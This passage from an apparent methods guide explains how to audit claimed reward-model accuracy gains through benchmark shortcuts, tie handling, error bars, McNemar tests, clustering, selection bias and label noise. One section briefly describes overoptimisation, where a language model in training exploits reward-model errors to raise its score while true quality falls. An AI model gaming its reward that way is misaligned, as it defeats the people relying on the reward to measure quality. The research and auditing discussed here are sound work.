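*AdaJudge* (2026) describes three RM-Bench scores, each covering three of the nine comparisons per prompt. Style favours the wrong answer in Hard comparisons, is equal in Normal ones and favours the correct answer in Easy ones. A model that scored answers only on how elaborate their style was would get 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, for an overall accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024, and even the best struggled to beat guessing on Hard.

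This design controls only length and Markdown, so other cues remain. In the chat domain, the developers made the rejected answers by inserting factual errors into answers by GPT-4o, and the edits may leave traces unrelated to truth. The domains also differ greatly in size, with 529 mathematics prompts but only 129 chat prompts among the 1,327 that Wang and colleagues list. Of the safety prompts, 284 call for a refusal and 157 are harmless requests that look alarming but call for a helpful answer, so always preferring the refusal would get 64% of them right.

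PPE's human votes avoid the problem of constructed wrong answers, but they also reflect users' taste for length and formatting. According to *S2J*, the questions in PPE's correctness part come from existing benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA, so models may have trained on them. Programs mark the answers to these questions, and a program that checks only the final result will accept a correct result reached by faulty reasoning.

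### How RewardBench 2 is built

The prompts in RewardBench 2 are mostly new, but its wrong answers can still contain surface cues. Malik and colleagues collected answers from 20 models, plus some written by people, and obtained the wrong ones differently in each domain.

The method matters most in Factuality, Safety and Focus. In Factuality, some wrong answers contain errors a model made naturally, while others come from a model told to make subtle mistakes. The team found that natural errors were harder for reward models to detect, but still included 269 prompts with induced errors because using only natural ones would have made the set too small. A gain on Factuality could therefore come from recognising deliberate mistakes, which are rare in real use.

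Each Safety item has one correct refusal and three answers that comply with the request, so a model that always favours refusals should do very well, unlike in the first RewardBench. In Focus, the correct answer responds to the original prompt and the three wrong ones respond to altered versions of it, which can make the correct answer stand out from the others. An LLM judge that reads all four answers together can use this difference, but a reward model that scores each answer separately can't do so directly.

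A domain score can change substantially without a new input feature. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same base model on two preference datasets. Switching datasets raised Focus from 71.3% to 93.7% and lowered Factuality from 74.3% to 62.9%, while the average over all six domains rose by only 3.2 points.

They also found that reward models slightly favour answers written by their own base model or a related one. If a new method and its baseline use different base models, this preference can create a gain when the new method's base model wrote more of the correct answers than the baseline's did.

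### What UNMASK found in RewardBench 2

In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, described an automated search for surface cues and applied it to RewardBench 2. The search has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as "more than 300 words".
2. A second language model checks the code, and the program removes patterns that duplicate one another.
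3. The program runs every pattern on 70% of the data and tests whether it predicts the label, with a correction for the number of patterns tried. It keeps a pattern only if the odds ratio is at least 1.5.
4. It repeats the test on the other 30% and drops the patterns that fail.

The odds ratio compares the odds of a label with and without the pattern. In Focus, 82% of the answers over 300 words were wrong, and the odds ratio was 6.4. These figures imply that about 58% of the shorter answers were correct, compared with 18% of the longer ones. The odds of being correct are therefore 1.40 for shorter answers and 0.22 for longer ones, a ratio of 6.4.

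| Domain | Prompts | Patterns that passed | Example | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | 163 | More than 3 bullet points | Wrong answers | 6.1 |
| Safety | 450 | 61 | Refusal of a request for personal information | Correct answers | 161 |
| Math | 183 | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Correct answers | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 475 | 3 | Markdown headings | Correct answers | 2.8 |
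| Ties | 102 | 195 | Answer much longer than the question | Wrong answers | 2.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 0 | – | – | – |

The most worrying cues for an audit are in Focus, where long answers, lists, bold text and the phrase "In summary" all predict a wrong answer. Ravuru and Srivastava link this to the known format bias of reward models, but that bias usually runs in the opposite direction, with models favouring long, formatted answers. An added input that made a model prefer short, plain answers would raise the model's Focus score and might lower its agreement with human votes elsewhere.

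The Safety result is less damaging than it looks from its odds ratio, because the task often requires refusing. Ravuru and Srivastava found something similar with film reviews, where words like "terrible" predict a negative label because they express the negative opinion. The mathematics phrase is probably characteristic of one of the stronger models in the pool, in which case it indicates which model wrote the solution rather than how good the solution is.

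The 195 patterns in Ties need more caution. One is the presence of a Harry Potter house name, which presumably comes from one or two questions with several correct answers each. The search split the data by label and apparently did not keep answers to the same question together. Answers to one question can therefore fall on both sides of the split, which makes a quirk of that question seem to replicate. The length cue in Ties is more general but modest.

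None of the 95 candidate patterns survived in precise instruction following. This may be because Malik and colleagues took all four answers to each prompt from the same model and used a program to check whether each one obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u". But 160 prompts may be too few to reveal weak cues, and the search can only find cues that a line of code can express, which excludes tone.

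UNMASK also has a stage that removes a pattern from the text and measures whether a model's prediction changes. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the language model BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Ravuru and Srivastava did not run this stage on RewardBench 2, so their results identify cues in the benchmark but don't show that any reward model uses them. An auditor can test for this by editing the answers and scoring them with both the baseline and the new model.

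Some developers now check for such cues. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether answers suit a particular user, reports that paraphrasing the answers left reward models' preferences mostly unchanged. It also reports that chosen answers share 1.6 to 1.8 times as many words with the user's rubric as rejected ones do. This overlap is reasonable if chosen answers cover what the user wants, but a reward model given the rubric as an added input could score well by matching words.

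### Equal scores and the Ties domain

RewardBench and RM-Bench count a pair as correct only if the chosen answer's score is strictly higher, so equal scores count as errors. Rounding can produce equal scores. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 4 and 8 are 0.03125 apart. RM-Bench's example scores of 4.48 for a correct answer and 4.47 for a wrong copy would both round to 4.46875, and a correctly ranked pair would count as an error.

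Suppose a model gets 220 of 400 pairs right and 140 wrong, and ties on the other 40. Its accuracy is 55% if ties count as wrong and 60% if they get half credit. Adding a tiny random number to every score would break the ties and raise the 55% to about 60% on average. An added input can do the same without carrying any information. The auditor should count the ties in both models and give each one half credit.

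This matters even more for LLM judges that rate answers from 1 to 10, because they often give several answers the same rating. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues give a judge half a point if the correct answer ties with one other answer for the top rating, a third if it ties with two, and a quarter if all four tie.

In the Ties domain, a model ideally gives all correct answers equal scores. Its result depends on both the ranking and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. If a model asked to "Name a color of the rainbow" scores red at 2.0, green at 1.4 and brown at 1.0, it ranks the answers correctly but fails the gap test, because the gap of 0.4 between green and brown is smaller than the spread of 0.6 between red and green. If an added input lowers red to 1.6, the model passes with the same ranking.

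RewardBench 2's final score is an unweighted average of its six domain scores, so each of the 102 Ties questions counts nearly five times as much as a Focus prompt. If a paper reports only the final score, its gain may come mostly from the reward model giving more similar scores to the correct answers on Ties questions.

### Reading a gain by subset

In this invented example, a reward model gains 3.2 points on RewardBench after researchers add an input.

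| Part | Pairs | Text only | With added input | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 340 (95.0%) | 344 (96.1%) | +1.1 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 274 (60.1%) | 342 (75.0%) | +14.9 |
| Safety | 740 | 636 (85.9%) | 636 (85.9%) | 0 |
| Mathematics | 447 | 358 (80.1%) | 358 (80.1%) | 0 |
| Code | 984 | 836 (85.0%) | 776 (78.9%) | −6.1 |
| Four-section average | – | 80.9% | 84.1% | +3.2 |
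| All pairs equal | 2,985 | 2,444 (81.9%) | 2,456 (82.3%) | +0.4 |

The new model gets only 12 more pairs right overall. The headline gain is large because the 68 pairs it gained in Chat Hard have over four times the weight of the 60 it lost in code.

An auditor should report these counts for every subset and check whether the gains are concentrated in subsets with a known shortcut. If 62 of the 68 extra pairs in Chat Hard are adversarial LLMBar pairs, for example, the added input may have helped the model identify which answer follows the instructions, or it may have made the model score polished answers lower. The auditor can test this by having a language model rewrite the correct answers in the style of the rejected ones, checking that they are still correct, and recomputing the added input. If the gain disappears, it came from style. The code losses also need checking, since the six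 languages share the same problems and 60 lost pairs could be just ten problems that the model now gets wrong in every language.

Probes can provide further evidence. Huo and colleagues train them to predict six qualities of an answer, including correctness and verbosity. If the added input makes verbosity easier to predict but not correctness, the gain more likely comes from a length cue. However, a probe can't show that the model uses the information it represents.

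A gain is more convincing if it appears both in subsets where a shortcut helps and in subsets where it hurts. In RewardBench 2, for example, Markdown headings are more common in correct answers in Factuality, while other formatting is more common in wrong answers in Focus. Simply favoring formatting more or less would therefore be unlikely to raise both scores.

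## Sampling error, label noise and choosing the best run

A gain that survives the checks for shortcuts can still come from luck. A test set is a small sample of the preference pairs it could have contained, and another sample would have given a different accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. If a reward model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs right, the typical distance between that figure and its accuracy on the whole population is the standard error:

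$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 364 pairs and an accuracy near 55%, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 49.9% to 60.1%, so this test can't quite distinguish the model from random guessing. Halving the interval would take four times as many pairs.

The standard error formula is unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars tend to be much too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case, if a model gets all 20 pairs in a subset right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 84% to 100%. This matters most for the small groups that audits produce, such as matched pairs or flagged items.

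### Training seeds and test pairs

Researchers often train a model with several random seeds and report the spread of the scores as an error bar. The seed sets the starting values of any new weights and the order of the training pairs. It doesn't change the test pairs, so if those 364 pairs happen to suit the added input unusually well, the scores rise for every seed. The spread stays small, and averaging over even fifty seeds doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of test pairs.

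*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions. One model gets 50 right and another 52, and neither ever changes its answers. Repeated runs would show no variation, but the number of correct answers has a standard error of 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better.

For a gain averaged over $k$ seeds and $n$ test pairs, the squared standard error has two parts:

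$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pairs}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seeds}}}{k}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{pairs}}$ is how much the gain varies from one test pair to another after averaging over many seeds, and $\sigma_{\text{seeds}}$ is how much the gain on the whole test set varies from seed to seed. Adding seeds reduces only the seed variation's contribution to the standard error. Suppose the test pairs contribute 2.4 points to the standard error and the gain varies by 1 point between seeds. With five seeds, the standard error is 2.44 points, but calculating it from seed variation alone would give 0.45.

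An audit needs estimates of both sampling error and the variation between training runs, because which is larger depends on the task. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) trained models on five tasks and found that changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance as redrawing the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports the opposite result for a fine-tuned language model. Its 1,000-item benchmark had a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

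When training runs differ only in their random seed, the one with the highest test score is often no better than the others on new data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs with the highest scores on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. In other cases, including short training and the unstable fine-tuning of one large language model, some runs really were better. Fine-tuned reward models could fit either pattern, and an auditor can check which by splitting the test pairs the same way.

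### McNemar's test

Two reward models scored on the same pairs get many of the same ones right and wrong. Those pairs contain no evidence about which model is more accurate. McNemar's test uses only the others: $b$ pairs that the new model gains and $c$ pairs that it loses. If the models were equally accurate, each of these pairs would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The test statistic, in the form that *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses, is

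$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time when the models are equally accurate. The same rise in accuracy can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many pairs changed. Both rows below have 364 test pairs and a net gain of 28.

| Gained | Lost | Rise in points | Chi-square | p-value | 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 32 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 0.004 | 2.6 to 12.8 |
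| 100 | 72 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 0.03 | 0.7 to 14.7 |

The intervals use the standard error of the paired difference, $\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}\,/\,n$, which is 2.6 points in the first row and 3.6 in the second. A baseline that got 200 pairs right and a new model that got 228 right would differ on about 177 pairs if their errors were unrelated. The models in the second row differ on 172, which would be odd if the new model were just the baseline with an extra input.

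Some versions of the test are slightly stricter. *LLMAdBench* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference between gains and losses before squaring it, which lowers the two values to 7.9 and 4.2. An exact version calculates the coin-toss probability directly. The choice of version matters only near the significance threshold. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found a 0.46-point gap between two language models on 10,042 questions that was significant by the chi-square version (p = 0.049) but not by the exact one (p = 0.054).

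Most papers report only the two accuracies, which aren't enough to calculate $b$ and $c$. Wang compared many language models two at a time and found that the standard error of the paired difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's accuracy. For 364 pairs and an accuracy near 55%, that is 2.6 points, the same as in the first row. This is a reasonable guess until the researchers release their results for each pair, although two versions of one reward model may differ on fewer pairs than Wang's models did.

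McNemar's test compares two trained models, so it can't show on its own that one training method is better than another. If retraining the baseline with a new seed changes its results on 80 pairs, and the new model differs from the baseline on 92, retraining alone would produce most of that difference. With several seeds for each method, the auditor can score each pair by the share of seeds that got it right, then calculate the standard error from the differences in those shares between the methods. This covers the error from the test pairs, but the variation between seeds needs a separate check.

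Testing on more benchmarks raises the chance of a false positive. If an added input does nothing and a paper tests it on seven independent benchmarks, the chance that at least one result has a p-value below 0.05 is 30%. The Holm procedure, which *LLMAdBench* also uses, corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on, stopping at the first failure. If the gain in the table were the best of seven results, the first row would pass and the second would fail.

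### The smallest gain a test can detect

An auditor can also ask what the test set could have detected in the first place. Kotawala gives the number of pairs needed to detect a true gain $\delta$ 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. If the two models differ on a share $d$ of the pairs, the formula becomes

$$n=\frac{7.85\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Solving it for $\delta$ gives the smallest gain, in points, that a test of a given size can reliably detect:

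| Test pairs | Models differ on 10% of pairs | On 25% | On 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 (JudgeBench) | 4.7 | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 2,985 (RewardBench) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

JudgeBench is so small that a true gain of 2 points would usually go undetected. A measured gain must be large to be statistically significant on this test, so a significant result will often exaggerate a small true gain.

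Sample-size calculators can lead an auditor to use too few paired items. Kotawala checked five formulas and tools on an example that requires 1,028 paired items. Three of them gave 515 after the user applied a common adjustment for pairing to the output.

### Clustering by prompt or user

All of these formulas assume independent pairs. Preference pairs often share a prompt or an annotator, and if the added input helps with one of a user's choices, it probably helps with the others. The test set then contains less information than its size suggests. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error. Let $d_i$ be 1 for a gained pair, −1 for a lost pair and 0 for an unchanged one, and let $\bar d$ be their average. Add up the deviations within each cluster before squaring:

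$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}}\Big(\sum_{i\in\text{cluster}}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Deviations in a cluster add up and increase the error if they tend to have the same sign, but if they are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, they were 1.62 and 0.86.

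For clusters of equal size $m$ in which the gains have a correlation of $r$, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)r}$. Suppose the 364 pairs in the earlier example, with its gain of 60 pairs against 32, come from 28 users with 13 pairs each. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard error from 2.6 points to 3.9, which reduces the gain from about three standard errors to about two. With so few users, the clustered estimate is itself rough, so adding users would help more than adding pairs from the same users.

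If pairs share both prompts and users, the auditor should calculate the clustered error once by prompt and once by user and rely on the larger one, or use a method that accounts for both groupings at once. Clustering can also change published rankings. Kotawala compared nine pairs of neighbouring models at the top of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and found four gaps too small for the test to resolve. Clustering the questions by subject raised that number to six.

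### Picking the best of several variants

Suppose a team tries five ways of feeding eye movements into a reward model, tests them all on the same 364 pairs, and reports the best score. Even if none of the five improves the model's true accuracy, that score will usually beat the baseline, because the highest of five noisy scores tends to have an error in its favor. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the same effect, known as the winner's curse, in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it. For $K$ variants, the expected excess is the standard error times the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal draws, which is 1.16 for five draws. With a standard error of 2.6 points, the best of five useless variants will appear to gain 3.0 points on average.

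Independent errors are the worst of the usual cases. Variants tested on the same pairs share part of their luck. If the pairs are unusually easy, every score rises, including the baseline's, and this doesn't help any variant win. Only the part of the error that differs between variants matters. Suppose the variants are equally accurate and any two of them differ on a share $d$ of the pairs. The gap between two scores then has a variance of $d/n$, and each variant contributes half of it. The expected excess is therefore

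$$m_K\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum. For 364 pairs and an accuracy near 55%, the average false gain in points is:

| Variants tried | $m_K$ | Independent errors | Variants differ on 25% of pairs | On 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Real models tend to share their errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

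Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured this inflation in their own model-search software, which had scored dozens of candidates on the test data and reported the highest score. A standard bound put the inflation at up to 1.30 points, but they measured 0.27. They attribute the gap to scoring all the candidates on the same test data. The bound is also loose, because it uses 2.72 as the expected maximum of 40 draws when the exact value is about 2.16. Even this small bias affected comparisons with rival systems, since many margins were tiny. Choosing on validation data instead, with everything else unchanged, lowered the software's share of wins from 37.5% to 32.7%.

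Choosing the best run on the test set is most harmful when only one of the models being compared gets this advantage. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. Choosing among 30 hyperparameter settings on the test set mildly inflated accuracy on all five, but barely changed the rankings when every model had the same advantage.

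The simplest fix is to use validation pairs to choose the variant, seed, stopping point and benchmark subset, then score only the chosen variant on the test pairs. An error bar around the winner's score isn't a substitute. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that winners' scores are consistently biased upward, and an ordinary confidence interval is still centered on the biased score.

If the test has already happened, a correction is possible. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the bias by resampling:

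1. Draw $m$ test items at random with replacement, where $m$ is smaller than the full number $N$. They use $N^{0.9}$, which would be 201 for 364 pairs.
2. Rank all the models on this sample and note the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on the full test set from its score on the sample.
4. Repeat thousands of times, average the differences and multiply by $\sqrt{m/N}$.
5. Subtract the result from the reported top score.

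On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, this correction lowers the top score from 79.2% to 78.3%. New models that took the lead in 2025 did so by a median of only 0.8 points. When Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark and checked them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method needs the results of every variant on every item, including unpublished variants. If those results are missing but the number of variants is known, the table above gives a rough amount to subtract.

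### Label noise and the accuracy ceiling

So far the labels have counted as correct. Suppose instead that 75% of them are right and the errors are random. A reward model with true accuracy $a$ agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its observed accuracy is

$$0.75a+0.25(1-a)=0.25+0.5a$$

If 75% of the labels are right, a perfect model would score 75%, and every observed gain is half the true gain. For example, if the baseline scores 60% and the new model 68%, their true accuracies are 70% and 86%, so the observed gain of 8 points corresponds to a true gain of 16 points. In general, if labels are right with probability $q$, a perfect model would score $q$, and the true gain is the observed gain divided by $2q-1$.

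| Labels that are right | Highest expected accuracy | True gain behind an observed 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 8.9 |
| 85% | 85% | 11.4 |
| 75% | 75% | 16.0 |
| 65% | 65% | 26.7 |

Noisy labels make a large gain harder to believe. They also make a real gain harder to detect. If the noise halves the measured gain, the standard error stays about the same, so the test needs four times as many pairs.

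Collecting more labels for each pair raises the ceiling on measured accuracy. If five annotators are each right 75% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 90% of the time. With these majority labels, an observed gain of 8 points corresponds to a true gain of only about 10 points.

### Annotator agreement

Researchers can't observe how many preference labels are right, but they can measure how often two annotators agree, which is a different number. If two annotators are each independently right 75% of the time, they agree on 62.5% of pairs, because both are right on 56.25% and both are wrong on 6.25%. The agreement of about 63% that Wang, He and colleagues cite for Anthropic's helpful and harmless data is therefore consistent with an accuracy ceiling near 75%.

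Agreement of 63% is also compatible with a lower ceiling. If everyone agrees on 26% of the pairs and the rest are coin tosses, agreement is again 63%, but no model can have an expected accuracy above 63%. In general, if two annotators agree on a share $A$ of pairs, the ceiling for predicting one annotator's choice from the text lies between $A$ and $\tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{2A-1}\right)$. For 63% agreement, the range is 63% to 75.5%, which fits the 60 to 70% that Lambert and colleagues gave for several older test sets.

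Agreement figures also depend on how researchers calculate them. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five raters per pair. On average, 74.1% of the raters side with the majority, but five raters tossing coins would reach 68.75%, because each rater's own vote helps to form the majority. *TASTE* treats any model accuracy above 78% on its data as suspect and names leakage as a likely cause.

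With several labels per pair, an auditor can estimate the accuracy ceiling directly. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits the annotators of each item into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one group and scores the models on the other. If a model beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, either the ceiling estimate is too low, the test labels have leaked, or the ceiling and the model's score were not calculated the same way.

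### Errors that aren't random

Annotators make more errors on close calls. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators also rate how strongly they prefer an answer. An additional annotator agreed with the others 3.65 points more often when their preferences were strong than when they were weak. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports a similar pattern on six preference datasets, where reward models closely matched the human labels on the pairs where the models were most certain. If half the pairs are clear and the other half have random labels, the accuracy ceiling is still 75%, but an overall gain of 8 points requires a gain of 16 points on the clear pairs. An auditor can check whether the gain is concentrated in the clear pairs.

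Shared biases are a more serious problem because a model can learn them. Suppose 25% of the labels are wrong, all because annotators picked the longer answer. A model that learns this habit can match 100% of the labels while picking the better answer 75% of the time. The accuracy ceiling no longer applies, and part of the gain from an added input may come from predicting the annotators' mistakes.

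Recorded inputs make it easier for a reward model to predict annotators' errors. If an annotator never scrolled to the end of the second answer, the mouse data may predict a careless choice of the first. This could lift accuracy above any ceiling estimated from text without making the model better at judging answers. A gain that came from predicting carelessness would disappear on fresh labels from annotators who read both answers in full.

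AI judges also have shared biases. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt add error that more test items don't remove. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than those that included this variation. On data from Chatbot Arena, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. If an AI judge labelled the test pairs, the auditor should relabel them with several judges and prompts and recalculate the gain each time.

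## Whether the gain holds on new data and in training

An error bar describes how much the gain might vary on other pairs from the same source. Testing whether the gain holds with new prompts, new annotators or a different base model requires new experiments. So does testing whether the reward model trains a better language model, which is usually the reason for building one.

### Fresh preference pairs

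The cleanest test uses pairs that researchers collect after fixing the features, the settings and the scoring formula, because nobody can have tuned the method to them. Frick and colleagues note that they can repeat PPE's collection of human votes at any time. Such a test takes little extra work with a derived input, but a recorded input requires new readers and the same equipment.

The fresh set should usually be larger than the original one, because a published gain is more likely to be too high than too low. Suppose a paper reports a gain of 6 points on 350 pairs, the true gain is 3, and the two models disagree on a quarter of the pairs. A second test on 350 pairs would detect the true gain only about one time in five. Raising that to four times in five takes 2,170 pairs. If the larger test measured a gain of 3 points, its 95% interval would run from 0.9 to 5.1. That would support a gain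 of about half the reported size, but it would still be consistent with the original result, which had an interval of 0.8 to 11.2.

RewardBench 2 tests reward models on new prompts. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench, but the newer benchmark's four-answer format could explain much of that drop. A more telling result is that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less well for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained themselves. They take this as a possible sign that developers had tuned to the first benchmark.

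### Other base models, larger training sets and replication

A gain may also appear only with one base model or one dataset. An auditor can repeat the comparison with a stronger base model and with preference pairs from different annotators, retraining the baseline each time and keeping the feature design fixed. If the gain from a derived input vanishes with the stronger base model, the original numbers may have been correct, but the input is of little use to anyone who can run that model.

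A helpful way to account for training set size is to estimate how many extra text pairs would produce the same gain. Suppose a text-only model trained on 10,000 pairs gets 66% accuracy, and adding eye movements raises this to 68%. If the text-only model also reaches 68% with 20,000 pairs, the eye movements improve accuracy as much as 10,000 more labelled pairs would, and the choice between them depends on cost. With 80,000 pairs, adding eye movements may not improve accuracy at all.

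Independent replication can mean rerunning the released code or reimplementing the method from its description. Rerunning the code shows whether it produces the published figures, but it also reproduces any bugs. The DeepSpeed bug that weakened the supervised baselines in several papers would have reappeared in every rerun that used the same version. Reimplementing the method is harder, but it can expose such a bug or any step the paper left out. Either way, the replicators should train the baseline themselves instead of copying its score.

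### Why higher accuracy may not produce a better language model

In one simple case, accuracy would be all anyone needed to know. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, consider a reward model whose score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, with both following normal distributions. If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality, then

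$$\text{Accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arcsin\rho,\qquad \text{best-of-}N\text{ improvement}=\rho\,m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws and the improvement is in standard deviations of quality. Raising accuracy from 60% to 66% raises $\rho$ from 0.31 to 0.48. With 16 candidates, the improvement grows from 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. A real 6-point gain should therefore be easy to notice downstream, provided the reward model's errors are random noise.

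A language model in training can find errors in the reward model that raise its score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that the reward model's score usually keeps rising, while true quality rises for a while and then often falls. Researchers call this problem overoptimisation, and larger reward models and more training data help reduce it.

Wen and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts the outcome. They trained ten reward models after randomly reversing different shares of the training labels. Each one in turn stood in for true human preferences (the "gold" model), with the other nine as imperfect copies. They then improved the same language model using a copy and, separately, using the gold model itself, and calculated

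$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ the original language model, $\pi$ the one improved with the copy and $\pi^*$ the one improved with the gold model. If the three language models score 2, 5 and 6, the copy produced 75% of the possible improvement.

Accuracy on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with this share under best-of-N sampling and 0.64 under proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Copies with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results. The relationship also varied with the type of prompt. On mathematics, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results but only 0.15 with PPO results.

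*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) suggests that poor calibration, which may not show up in accuracy, may help explain the weak link. Wen and colleagues found little support for this. A standard measure of calibration error had rank correlations of only 0.17 and 0.06 with the outcomes. Comparing more answers per prompt helped slightly.

### Reward variance and the kinds of error

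Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. Training makes an answer more likely when its score is above the average for the language model's current answers, and the size of the increase depends on how far above the average it is. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, the language model learns slowly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the variance of these scores the reward variance. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have a tiny reward variance if the large differences in score all involve answers that the language model almost never writes.

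Their main experiment used ArmoRM as the gold model and Pythia-2.8B as the language model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They built a sixth, with perfect accuracy, by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, with all scores on a common scale.

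| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold order, smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model improved Pythia much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass over the prompts, the rise in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation depends partly on the artificial model, and these correlations were calculated from very few reward models. The middle rows matter more for an audit because accuracy on other models' answers, which benchmarks usually measure,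 was almost the same for both, while accuracy on Pythia's own answers differed by more than 5 points.

The effect of an error also depends on which answer is mis-scored. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong score for an answer the language model almost never writes has little effect on training, and that some errors help. In one of the paper's simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a more common but mediocre one has 0.8, and the rest have −1. Training on the true rewards gets stuck for a long time on the mediocre answer, but wrongly scoring that answer at −1 lets training reach the best one sooner.

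They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A version of accuracy that doesn't penalize harmless errors usually predicted the results better, but its correlation didn't exceed 0.4 either.

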